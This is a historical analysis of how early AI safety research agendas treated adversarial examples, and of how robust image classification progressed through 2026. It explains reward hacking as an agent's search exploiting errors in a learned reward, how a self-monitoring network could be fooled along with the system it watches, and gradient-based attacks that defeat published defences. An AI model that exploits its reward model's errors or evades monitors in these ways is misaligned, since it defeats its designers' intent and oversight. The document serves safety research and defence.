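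- Multiple rewards. The designers combine several reward functions, for example by taking the lowest score. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour might affect all of them together. Transfer between models and the failure of Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble were direct evidence for this warning.
- Adversarial blinding. The designers prevent the agent from learning how its reward is produced. But Papernot and colleagues' attack of February 2016 needed only the target's answers, and an agent receives an answer of this kind whenever it gets a reward.
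- Reward capping. The designers limit the highest possible reward. In the example with the rare flaw, a cap of 4 would leave about 42 options tied for first place, of which ten would be flawed. That is a real improvement, but a network's confidence already has a cap of 100%, and fooling images came very close to it.

The only experiments that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes for reward hacking concern a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can distort its own perceptions. The paper proposes no experiment in which researchers attack a learned reward and measure the result. It therefore reaches the fourth level of this report's scale, a mechanism with a consequence for safety. The image experiments are more than an illustration, because the passage on abstract rewards would be far less convincing without them. The paper's recommendation of adversarial training points to an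 existing method rather than setting a task, though one could argue that it justifies the fifth level.

### An accident that works like an attack

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes attacks on learned systems in a list of related problems near the end, along with privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy. A footnote distinguishes security problems, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition system, from abuse, such as a criminal training a "smart hacker" to break into a website. Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful overlap between these subjects and their own but did not describe any.

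Separating accidents from attacks had advantages. Security researchers already had their own community and methods, and a paper about everything that could go wrong would have been less useful. The two risks also require different calculations, because accident risk depends mostly on average-case performance and attack risk on the worst case.

Reward hacking doesn't fit this division. It is an accident because nobody intends harm, but the agent searches for high scores as persistently as an attacker searches for errors, so the error rate on random inputs is the wrong measure of risk. The most relevant evidence came from people who had studied attacks, and Amodei and colleagues listed half of it under topics outside their subject. Readers interested in accidents had no indication that Papernot's or Nguyen's experiments also bore on reward hacking.

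The definition of an accident does not clearly exclude attacks. If a stranger can fool a driverless car with an altered road sign, the car behaves in a way its designers did not intend, and one can reasonably blame their design. The stranger's malice puts the case under security. A designer who looked only for accidents might leave the flaw in place because nobody had attacked the car yet. A later agent that maximised a reward based on the same vision system could then trigger it without an attacker.

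### Distributional change without adversarial examples

In their section on distributional change, Amodei and colleagues consider models trained on one distribution and used on another. They want a model that often performs well on the new distribution and detects when it is performing badly. GoogLeNet had done neither with the altered panda, but the section relies on other examples, such as speech recognisers that make mistakes on noisy recordings with high confidence.

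Most of the methods they review would not have helped with adversarial images. One is to reweight the training examples, on the assumption that the correct label for a given input stays the same:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x), with each training example weighted by p*(x)/p₀(x)

The altered panda satisfies the assumption, since it is still a panda. But the training set contains almost no images with such a pattern to give more weight to. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly unless p₀ and p* are close. Another approach estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled inputs by assuming that certain errors are independent. An attacker who changes thousands of pixels for a single purpose could easily violate that assumption.

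"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to discussing adversarial examples in a passage on "contracts", the guarantees that one part of a software system provides to another. It says most learned models are guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare and difficult to check, and it calls this contract extremely brittle. The image experiments would have shown how brittle it is, because a change that nobody could see was enough to break it.

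Leaving out adversarial examples was defensible, because unfamiliar inputs and opponents need different remedies. But the subject did not require it, since MIRI's next agenda covers nearly the same problem and cites two of the image papers.

### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI (2016) announced a machine-learning programme on 4 May, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and released its agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on 27 July. The agenda, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out eight research topics for systems that resemble those of 2016 but are far more capable. MIRI said in the accompanying post, *New paper* (2016), that it would split its time about equally between this agenda and its older one.

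The two agendas were connected. Taylor and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with many of their initial ideas, and Amodei and Olah with some. Amodei and colleagues in turn thank Jessica Taylor. But the MIRI group wanted stronger guarantees, such as that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". A model with excellent average accuracy can fall far short of that, so adversarial examples were an obvious obstacle.

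Taylor and colleagues cite Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper in three sections and Nguyen and colleagues' paper in one. They do not cite the 2013 paper or the paper on attacking a model without access to its weights.

### Ambiguity identification

The first topic, inductive ambiguity identification, develops the idea from MIRI's 2014 agenda that a system should ask a person about cases its training data leave ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old story, which they call a parable, about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to judge brightness. The researcher Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory, in which a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

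They cite the image experiments to explain why ordinary networks don't make queries. They write that these networks are "notoriously overconfident" and so fail to detect when their confidence should be low. This is a fair use of the two papers, although it covers only the networks' confidence and not how someone can search for the errors.

One of the methods they discuss, called KWIK for "Knows What It Knows", is more relevant to adversarial examples than they point out. Taylor presented it as a game in a talk at the EA Global conference, of which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is the written version. The game goes as follows:

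1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true.
2. An input arrives. The learner may state the probability that a person would give it a certain label, and loses the game if it is wrong by more than ε.
3. The learner may instead output ⊥, meaning "ambiguous". It then sees a person's label and can use it to rule out hypotheses.
4. The learner wins if it never loses in step 2 and outputs ⊥ only a limited number of times.

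The simplest version has yes-or-no answers and no random variation in people's labels. The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The true one is always among them, so every answer is right. When they disagree, the learner asks a person, whose reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 1,000 hypotheses needs at most 999 questions. The argument holds for any inputs, so the learner makes no errors even if an attacker chooses all of them, which is the kind of worst-case guarantee that image classifiers lacked.

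But it was available only for small sets of hypotheses or for simple linear hypotheses. A deep network has too many possible settings of its weights to list. If a designer kept every network that fitted the training images, some would disagree about almost any new photograph, and the system would ask constantly. If the designer kept only a dozen, the transfer experiments suggest that all twelve might agree on the wrong label for an altered image. Taylor and colleagues stress that the true hypothesis also has to be in the set. If no network in the set has learned what people mean by "panda", their agreement doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

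Taylor described another approach in the talk. A system has prior beliefs Q about which labelling rule f is correct, and these differ from the unknown true probabilities P. She assumed that Q is not too far off:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f

If we add this up over all the rules under which a given decision would be disastrous, the true probability of disaster is at most k times the one the system calculates. If k is 1,000 and the system accepts only risks it calculates to be below one in a million, the true risk is below one in a thousand. GoogLeNet gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7% on an image that was certainly a panda, so k would have to be at least 143 in its case. Taylor reported promising but incomplete results for some simple settings.

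The MIRI agenda also covers inputs that change in response to the system. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviet army disguising its tanks after learning about the classifier, compare this to spammers' behaviour, and cite a 2011 paper on adversarial machine learning. They discuss natural novelty and deliberate evasion under one heading, whereas Amodei and colleagues had kept the two separate.

### Conservative concepts

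A system that identifies ambiguity asks a person to settle doubtful cases, while one with a conservative concept settles them itself, always in the safer direction. MIRI explains the difference with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, and one with a conservative concept would assume they are not.

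Taylor and colleagues' main example is a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. Because of adversarial examples, they reject the obvious method of training a classifier and producing whatever object it most confidently labels "screwdriver". They also explain why the usual test would not reveal the problem. The training set contains few of the strange objects that the classifier ought to reject, and a system that maximises the classifier's score will produce objects quite different from those in the set. This is another form of the argument about learned rewards, and it is more explicit here than in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

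They are also more doubtful about adversarial training. They write that many models, including current neural networks, will still have other adversarial examples even after developers add many correctly labelled ones to the training set. They give no source for this, but it matches what Nguyen and colleagues had found when they repeatedly retrained LeNet on fooling images.

They also object, less convincingly, that people may find it hard to label the "weird" examples correctly. That is true of some borderline screwdrivers, but in the famous experiments the model mislabeled images that anyone could label correctly, such as the altered panda.

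Taylor's talk blurs the same distinction. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), in its slides of 6 August, cites Goodfellow and colleagues under the heading "edge cases that still satisfy the goal". MIRI's written version uses the panda to illustrate the same problem as a tiny, enormous or toxic sandwich. But a tiny sandwich is literally a sandwich, so the problem there is that the designer's concept is too broad. The altered panda is not a gibbon in any sense, and a classifier that labels it one has failed to learn the designer's concept at all.

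The proposed remedy, a conservative concept, excludes objects that are unlike the training examples. It should work fairly well against fooling images, which resemble no real photograph. But an altered panda is extremely close to a real photograph, so a system would need a measure of similarity that separates the two. Taylor and colleagues suggest reducing each object to its important features, for example with an autoencoder, generating new objects that match the training examples on those features, and adding an anomaly detector. They warn that the autoencoder might have adversarial examples of its own. Gu and Rigazio's 2014 experiment, which Taylor and colleagues do not cite, had already supported that warning.

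### A second learned target, and a weaker search

Sabour and colleagues' attack on a network's internal features bears on another proposal in the agenda. To give a system a goal in the world, such as a sandwich in the room, Taylor and colleagues suggest learning a compact description φ of the state of the world. A person puts a sandwich in the room, and the system records this goal state, G. It then values any other state S by

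U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

To maximise U, the system must find a state whose features are as close as possible to those of the goal. Sabour and colleagues' attack had the same objective, with one image in place of S and another in place of G, except that it also limited visible changes. It produced pictures that met this objective but looked nothing like the target. Taylor and colleagues discuss how the system might fool itself with a printed picture of a sandwich or a virtual-reality world, but not the possibility that φ itself has errors of this kind. An agent would have to bring about such a state by acting, which is harder than editing pixels, so the experiment raises a question about the proposal but does not refute it.

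Their topic of mild optimisation offers protection by weakening the search instead of repairing the classifier. Taylor had proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of its options. In the example of a reward that overrates one option in 100,000 by 20, the highest-scoring 1% of a million options is 10,000 options, including the ten flawed ones. The quantilizer therefore picks a flawed option about once in a thousand tries and gets an average true value of about 2.7, compared with 1.5 for an agent that always takes the highest score.

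A quantilizer works only if a random option from its starting set is fairly safe. If it picks at random from the best 1%, it can make any option at most 100 times more likely than a random choice from the whole set would, so a harm that is rare enough in the whole set stays rare. Taylor and colleagues admit that it is hard to find a set in which random choices are safe and the best 1% still accomplish the task. Mild optimisation would have given researchers something to try while no reliable defence for the classifier existed, though Taylor and colleagues do not present it as an answer to adversarial examples.

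*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* barely reaches the fifth level of uptake. It names adversarial examples as an instance of the failure it aims to prevent, explains why the standard remedy is not enough, and proposes that researchers combine feature reduction with anomaly detection and test where the combination fails. A researcher could have started on that in August 2016. The task is less specific than the experiments that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes for its other topics, and Taylor and colleagues concede that they do not yet know what would count as a good conservative concept.

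## 2015 to early 2017: who connected adversarial examples to AI safety at the time

Seshia and Sadigh (2016), two researchers at Berkeley, completed *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper on proving that AI systems are safe, less than a week after Olah announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper, dated 26 June 2016, cites the agenda and warns that adversarial perturbations are a concern for driverless cars. Several other people wrote about AI safety between 2015 and early 2017 with much the same literature available. Most described learned models as fragile or open to attack, but few mentioned the image experiments, and fewer still connected them with systems that learn their goals. Their writings are the best check on hindsight because they show what informed people thought worth saying at the time.

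### Fragile models and surprising inputs

Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning when he posted the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in June 2015, a year before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Steinhardt (2015) concluded that AI deserved as much engineering care as a bridge and, tentatively, that it deserved precautions beyond that.

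On the first, he wrote that learned models were opaque, fragile, poorly understood and hard to divide into parts that engineers could manage separately. His evidence of fragility was a program for picking out names in text, whose accuracy was 92% on one collection and 58% on another that looked much the same, though nobody was trying to cause errors. He did not mention adversarial examples, although they would have been stronger evidence that the models were poorly understood. He wrote that researchers could at least rely on a model when the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. The image experiments had shown that this assurance covers little, because models failed on images almost identical to ordinary test images.

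In the second half of the essay, Steinhardt pointed out that an AI with a false belief may notice that its predictions fail, but that it might never get similar evidence that it has learned the wrong values. The early agendas needed this distinction. MIRI's 2014 agenda had left computer vision to future systems on the grounds that an agent has reason to correct its own eyesight, but the distinction explains why the same flaw would persist in a learned goal. Steinhardt described both fragile models and uncorrected values in the essay, but did not combine them into the argument about learned rewards that he and his co-authors published a year later.

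He proposed research on learning values, learning from weak or indirect evidence, formal specification, transparency and the likely effects of AI. None of this concerned altered inputs. Under formal specification, he asked how anyone could state mathematically that a system transcribes speech well. Adversarial examples suggest part of an answer, because a designer can require that a tiny change to the input must not affect the output, without first defining "panda" or "correct transcript". His references include the Future of Life Institute's longer survey, which has an item on the instability of deep learning, so he had a pointer to the experiments, though he may not have noticed it.

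In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, two senior AI researchers, wrote a column called *Rise of Concerns About AI* for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They sorted the near-term risks into software errors, cyberattacks, overly literal obedience, the handover of control between people and machines, and economic effects. They wrote that cars and home robots must perform well even on "surprising or confusing inputs", and suggested a self-monitoring design in which a second process watches the system and steps in if its behaviour diverges from the designer's intentions.

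An adversarial image is a hard case for such a monitor. GoogLeNet had been more confident about the altered panda than about the original, so a monitor that checked for low confidence would not have flagged it. A monitor with its own sensor might do better. But if the monitor is another network that takes the same image as input, an attacker can target both together, as Gu and Rigazio had done with their autoencoder and classifier.

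Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote that AI algorithms are as vulnerable to cyberattack as any other software, and warned that adversaries could tamper with training data or with the preferences encoded in a system. They did not mention attacks on a trained model through its inputs. Their comparison with other software understates the problem, because programmers can usually patch the bug behind an ordinary attack, whereas a network that mislabels an adversarial image is running exactly as written. Like the Future of Life Institute's writers, Dietterich and Horvitz recommended machine learning for recognising malicious software without mentioning that Biggio and colleagues had already evaded such detectors.

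### An adversary with a budget

In the video accompanying the Communications of the ACM column *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich called robustness to "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. He made this the subject of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, at its conference of 12–17 February 2016 (*30th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Phoenix 2016*, 2016). The text of the address was published in October 2017. It mentions a poker program's 2017 victory, so it cannot be an exact record of the talk, but Dietterich had well over a year to add anything he thought was missing.

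In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) discusses driverless cars, saying that learned vision systems sometimes make errors no human would make and asking how many such errors society will tolerate. He does not say which errors he means. He lists cyberattack among five threats to robustness, then concentrates on two others: mistakes in a system's model of the world and features the model leaves out. The address does not discuss adversarial examples or cite the papers on them.

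This is surprising because an adversary appears throughout its mathematics. Dietterich describes robust optimisation as a game in which an opponent may disturb the numbers in a problem, but only within a fixed total budget. He then reports a theorem by Shie Mannor and colleagues from 2009. For a linear support vector machine, ordinary regularisation is equivalent to solving

min_h max_{δ₁,…,δ_N} Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ λ

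Here h is the classifier, L is the loss and δᵢ is the change to training example i. Apart from the budget, this is the min-max objective that two groups had proposed for deep networks in November 2015. They let the adversary change every image by up to ε, whereas Dietterich has all the training examples share a total budget λ. With 1,000 examples and a budget of 10, the adversary could change one example by 10 or each of them by 0.01. For a linear classifier with weights w, the total loss rises by at most 10‖w‖ either way, which is why a single penalty on the weights can replace the adversary.

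The shared budget makes the adversary much weaker. If it could change each of the 1,000 examples by 10, the bound on the damage would be a thousand times larger. Dietterich presents the adversary as a way of understanding generalisation. Intuitively, Dietterich suggests, a model has overfitted if its loss rises sharply when someone perturbs the training examples. Dietterich had the right formula for the problem, but the best-known adversarial examples contradicted this intuition. The networks in the image experiments had overfitted badly by this definition, yet they did very well on new images.

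Dietterich's discussion of cautious planning involves the same opponent. A planner can maximise the average of the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. In his illustration, this raises the average of the worst 10% from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up some of the best outcomes. The cautious plan is also the best reply to an adversary who can make any sequence of events up to ten times more likely. This helps when a model's probabilities are somewhat wrong. But an attacker who chooses the input can exceed the tenfold limit, since making a one-in-a-million event certain multiplies its probability by a million.

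Dietterich's closest parallel to the image experiments was an example from his own laboratory. His group trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories and found it accurate on a separate test set. But real samples would also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 categories. The group tried rejecting images when the system had low confidence. The system rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects when the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal.

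Nguyen and colleagues had explained fooling images in much the same way. Dietterich's remedy was an anomaly detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs before the classifier sees them. In one test, the detector learned the letters A and B and then had to spot all the others. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for Dietterich's work on anomaly detection and explanation. Such a detector might catch a fooling image but miss an altered panda, because the altered image is very close to a familiar one.

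Dietterich also urged researchers to give machines several ways of understanding the same thing. A person can recognise an arch by its shape, or by having to change hands when pushing a toy car through it. This is a better version of the "two perspectives" safeguard in the Future of Life Institute's survey than adding a second image network, because an attacker who alters the picture of an arch doesn't change what happens to the toy car. But Dietterich was thinking of unusual arches, and did not suggest testing the idea against an attack.

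### Altered images and driverless cars

Seshia and Sadigh started from formal verification, in which an engineer supplies mathematical models of a system and its environment, along with a requirement. A program then tries to prove that the system meets the requirement in that environment, and usually returns a counterexample if the system does not. They named five obstacles to doing this for AI: describing the environment, stating the requirement, modelling a system that learns, generating training and test data, and making the proofs feasible for large systems.

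Adversarial examples are Seshia and Sadigh's main evidence for the fourth. They cite four papers to show that various learning algorithms "can fail under small adversarial perturbations", and write that this raises concerns about using such algorithms in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving. One of the four, the fooling-images paper, does not really fit, since its images are not small changes to anything. Still, they state directly that the experiments matter for safety, and they follow this with a research task.

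The task is to find a change r that alters a classifier's answer, so that f(x) ≠ f(x + r), preferably for many inputs. They add that the altered inputs must be legal and look realistic, and propose to generate them with a technique called control improvisation, which works under three constraints. For a car's camera, one could fill them in as follows:

- A hard constraint defines which inputs are legal, for example images that the camera could actually produce.
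- A soft constraint keeps the images similar to real road scenes.
- A randomness requirement makes the program vary its output instead of producing the same few scenes repeatedly.

The first two constraints improve on a norm because they can allow a large but realistic change, such as a shadow across a sign. The variety required by the third helps in training, but Szegedy and colleagues had found that random changes hardly ever cause the errors that a directed search finds at once. A generator that satisfied all three constraints could therefore still miss the worst images unless it was directed towards them. Seshia and Sadigh acknowledged that the theory was in its infancy.

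Because nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian, Seshia and Sadigh also proposed stating the requirement for the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object. A wrong label then counts as a failure only if it leads the car to break that rule. This works because distance is easy to define. The agendas were concerned with goals such as "a clean office", for which nobody could write the requirement, so the learned classifier has to supply it. Seshia and Sadigh mentioned learning people's reward functions from their behaviour and asked for guarantees about the accuracy of such models, but they did not raise the possibility that these models could have adversarial examples too.

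On the scale used for the agendas, this is a research problem with proposed work, but adversarial perturbations take up only a few sentences of the challenge and a short section on the remedy. Those sentences are more striking to readers who know the later history than they would have been in 2016.

### Attackers and misaligned systems

Paul Christiano, another co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went furthest in connecting attacks with an AI's own misbehaviour. His *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) considers events so bad that a system must not cause them even once, which makes average performance a poor guide to safety. His *Red Teams* (2016) proposes having an opposing team search for situations in which the system would cause a catastrophe, so that developers can train it to behave well in them. This proposal shares a limitation with adversarial training, since a system that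 withstands one search may fail against a better one.

In *Security and AI Alignment* (2016), Christiano argued that the two fields overlap heavily, because a weakness that an attacker can exploit could often make a system act against its designers' wishes even without an attacker. His argument gave safety researchers a reason to study attacks even if they never expected anyone to attack their systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed security as a neighbouring subject a few months earlier.

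The US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, released in October 2016, includes a strategy for safe and secure AI. It treats adversarial machine learning as a security problem, separate from long-term safety. The section on attacks describes the field as the study of how someone could compromise a system by contaminating its training data, modifying its algorithms or subtly changing an object so that the system fails to recognise it. The long-term section recommends research on value learning and on self-monitoring much like that of Dietterich and Horvitz.

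In February 2017, OpenAI published *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples*, whose writers included Goodfellow and Papernot. They called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that people could work on immediately and that was hard enough to need a serious research effort. They also argued that the problem mattered beyond security. Much of AI safety concerns whether very capable agents will behave as their designers intend, and adversarial examples showed that even simple existing algorithms behaved in ways nobody intended. The post explains why apparent defences had failed and recommends a software library for testing models against attacks. The agendas can't be faulted for missing the post, since it came out after them, but it shows what specialists in adversarial examples had concluded within eight months of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

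The table compares these writings on the point that matters most for the agendas, whether anyone linked altered inputs with goals that go wrong.

| Writers | Date | Attacks through altered inputs | Goals that go wrong | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | June 2015 | No | Yes, wrongly learned values | No |
| Dietterich and Horvitz | October 2015 | No, only tampering with data and preferences | Yes, instructions taken literally | No |
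| Dietterich | February 2016, printed October 2017 | Only as a mathematical device | Named, then set aside | No |
| Seshia and Sadigh | June 2016 | Yes | Only as inaccurate models of people's rewards | No |
| Christiano | 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US strategic plan | October 2016 | Yes | Yes, in a separate part | No |
| OpenAI | February 2017 | Yes | Yes, as unintended behaviour | Yes, as an early sign |

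Christiano had co-written one agenda, and Taylor and colleagues credited him with many of the ideas in the other. So in these writings, only people already close to the agendas or to the image experiments made the link, which makes it hard to argue that any competent outsider would have seen it. But outsiders could see the simpler lesson, that an attacker could fool a learned component in a machine that people's lives depend on, since Seshia and Sadigh published it.

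### Reasons to expect more by the end of 2016

The experiments were easy to find and had held up well. Szegedy and colleagues' result was three years old by December 2016, and several groups had reproduced the effect with their own attacks. The agendas' authors also had direct access to the specialists, most obviously in the case of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Seshia and Sadigh worked in formal methods, not image recognition, and still found four relevant papers for a short position paper. By mid-2016, nobody could reasonably claim not to know the basic result. Access alone doesn't show how important the result should have seemed, and Steinhardt and Dietterich passed over it even though they knew machine learning well.

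A stronger argument comes from the safety researchers' own standards. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of some discoverable fact. A learned reward with hidden errors is such a solution, because it works only until the agent finds an error. When introducing her talk on the agenda for MIRI, Taylor also thought it plausible that future general systems would share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the time. Anyone who accepted both statements had reason to treat a widespread flaw in learned classifiers as a central problem.

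That argument is sound but applies mainly to one document. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 for systems whose design nobody could predict, so they had not accepted the second statement. Taylor and colleagues did accept it, but they also rejected the plain classifier and looked for conservative concepts instead. It is fair to criticize them for citing too few of the experiments, but they did not miss the problem.

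There was also a tactical reason to give the experiments more room. Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. That October, Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had received the focus on superintelligence poorly. Olah wanted safety concerns to rest on real machine-learning research. Researchers could reproduce adversarial examples in an afternoon on existing networks, and the results bore on both driverless cars and learned goals. Few examples would have suited a sceptical audience better. An agenda doesn't have to use the most persuasive example, but the persuasive value of this one weakens the excuse that the topic would have distracted from the agenda's purpose.

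### Reasons for giving the experiments little space

The first defence is that the errors needed an attacker. Random noise rarely caused them, so a robot in ordinary use might never meet one, and an author concerned with accidents could reasonably have set them aside. This defence holds up well for a component that only perceives the world, but it fails for a learned reward, because the agent's own search for high reward can find the errors without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues had published this counterargument by June 2016. Before then, readers had to assemble it themselves from separate ideas, and even Steinhardt, who had most of those ideas available in 2015, did not combine them in print.

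A second defence is that the experiments concerned labels on pictures, whereas the agendas concerned agents that act. Attacks had also worked on spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files, and on linear models as well as deep ones. But through the end of 2016, the best-known experiments all attacked classifiers, and none showed an agent exploiting a learned reward in this way. In February 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues altered the screens of video games and found that small perturbations made trained agents play much worse. Two years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked in its survey how deep learning's instability would affect such agents. So when the agendas appeared, it was still an inference that agents would share the classifiers' weakness. The lack of experiments was a good reason to be cautious about conclusions, but a research agenda is partly meant to identify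 missing experiments.

People could also hope that better training would solve the problem, because ordinary errors were falling fast. Dietterich reports that the share of images for which the best classifiers left the right label out of their top five guesses fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, and that the error rate of Google's speech recogniser fell from 23% to 8% in two years. Adversarial training had helped on digits, and until July 2016 defensive distillation seemed to work almost perfectly. This is a substantial defence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it is weakened because the falling error rates were all averages, and altered images had fooled the same networks that had made this progress. By the end of 2016, distillation had failed and adversarial training on ImageNet had stopped only single-step attacks, so the general rate of progress was no longer a good enough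 reason to expect an easy solution.

The last defence, which explains the most, is that evidence of other problems competed for attention. The name-finding program in Steinhardt's essay got 42% of its answers wrong on the second collection without being attacked. A developer would meet that problem in the first week of use. Dietterich's insect classifier could not recognise a twig as something new. Baum's list of near-term problems included automated racial and gender bias, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from robots in medicine, manufacturing and transport. Someone assigning a year of research in 2015 could sensibly have chosen to study unfamiliar inputs rather than adversarial ones.

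Competition for space justifies covering a topic briefly, but not omitting it from the passage where it belongs, since a citation and a sentence take up almost no room. The other evidence also didn't show the same thing as the image experiments, because it concerned average performance rather than the worst case.

### The omissions that remain

None of these defences excuses the omission in the security section of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, as republished in *AI Magazine* in late 2015. The section is about attackers, so the need for an attacker is no reason to leave adversarial examples out. It also overlooks attacks on malware detectors, which the defence about image labels doesn't cover. Dietterich and Horvitz left the same gap in October 2015, so the omission was common among well-informed people. That makes it easier to understand, but the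 relevant papers had been available for years and required no speculation about advanced AI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that a learned reward could have adversarial examples, which hardly anyone else had put in print, but proposed no experiment to test this. The tools for one already existed. A researcher could have trained a network to score pictures of a simulated room for cleanliness, used a program to search for the arrangement of objects with the highest score, and asked people to rate the top-scoring arrangements. Comparing longer searches with shorter ones would have shown whether people's ratings fell behind the network's scores. Within days, Seshia and Sadigh proposed a search of this general kind for road scenes.

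The case against MIRI's 2014 agenda is the weakest because the best evidence was only weeks old, MIRI had deliberately chosen problems that did not depend on current methods, and nobody had yet published the argument about learned rewards. The remaining criticism is that the agenda's reasoning about vision was flawed. Steinhardt published the missing premise six months later but did not mention adversarial images.

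## 2017 to 2026: whether the weakness persisted and mattered for safety

At the end of 2016, researchers had no reliable defence against adversarial examples, but nobody had yet shown what happens when a large network trains against a thorough search for the worst permitted change. Researchers tried this in 2017, and the best protected image classifiers of 2026 still make many of the same errors. The safety agendas, however, were mostly about agents with badly learned goals, and a flaw in image classifiers could last for decades without affecting such agents. Judging whether the weakness mattered for those agendas therefore requires evidence from game-playing programs, learned rewards and language models.

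### Training against a thorough search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the min-max objective that two groups had proposed in November 2015. Those groups had approximated the attacker's best move with a single step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

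x ← project(x + α sign(∇J))

Here α is the step size, and "project" enforces the limit. To check whether this search was missing images with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resisted this one should resist the others too.

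The table gives the accuracy of their retrained networks. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST and 8 brightness steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack with knowledge of the weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest search tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the protection lowered accuracy by about eight points. The method also failed on small networks, which learned to give every image the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the full search.

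In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017), Madry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". This was a reasonable hope for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, their network still failed on more than half of the attacked images. They called this far from satisfactory but expected larger networks to do better.

### Defences that hid the gradient

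*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine were said to withstand attackers who knew how they worked. Seven had only made the gradient useless to an attacker, as distillation had. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

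Some of the seven defenses cleaned the image before classifying it, using a step g that has no usable gradient. Since g(x) is nearly the same as x, the attacker can run g normally but compute the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces a misclassified image.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One kept 15% accuracy under attack, and the other, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47%, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

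Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that attackers do better without the model's weights than with them. Papernot and colleagues had seen this in their own tests of adversarial training in 2016. The mechanism was therefore known by 2018, which makes it more surprising that the inventors of seven accepted defences had overlooked it.

Later defences failed too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 on its CIFAR-10 list are less than 2% accurate under attack, and two of them had appeared at major conferences.

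### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best model on the leaderboard in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares that model with earlier ones and with the paper's estimate for people, again with a limit of 8 brightness steps.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, attacked images |
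|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| People (estimate) | not given | 90.46% |

Another model scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher figure.

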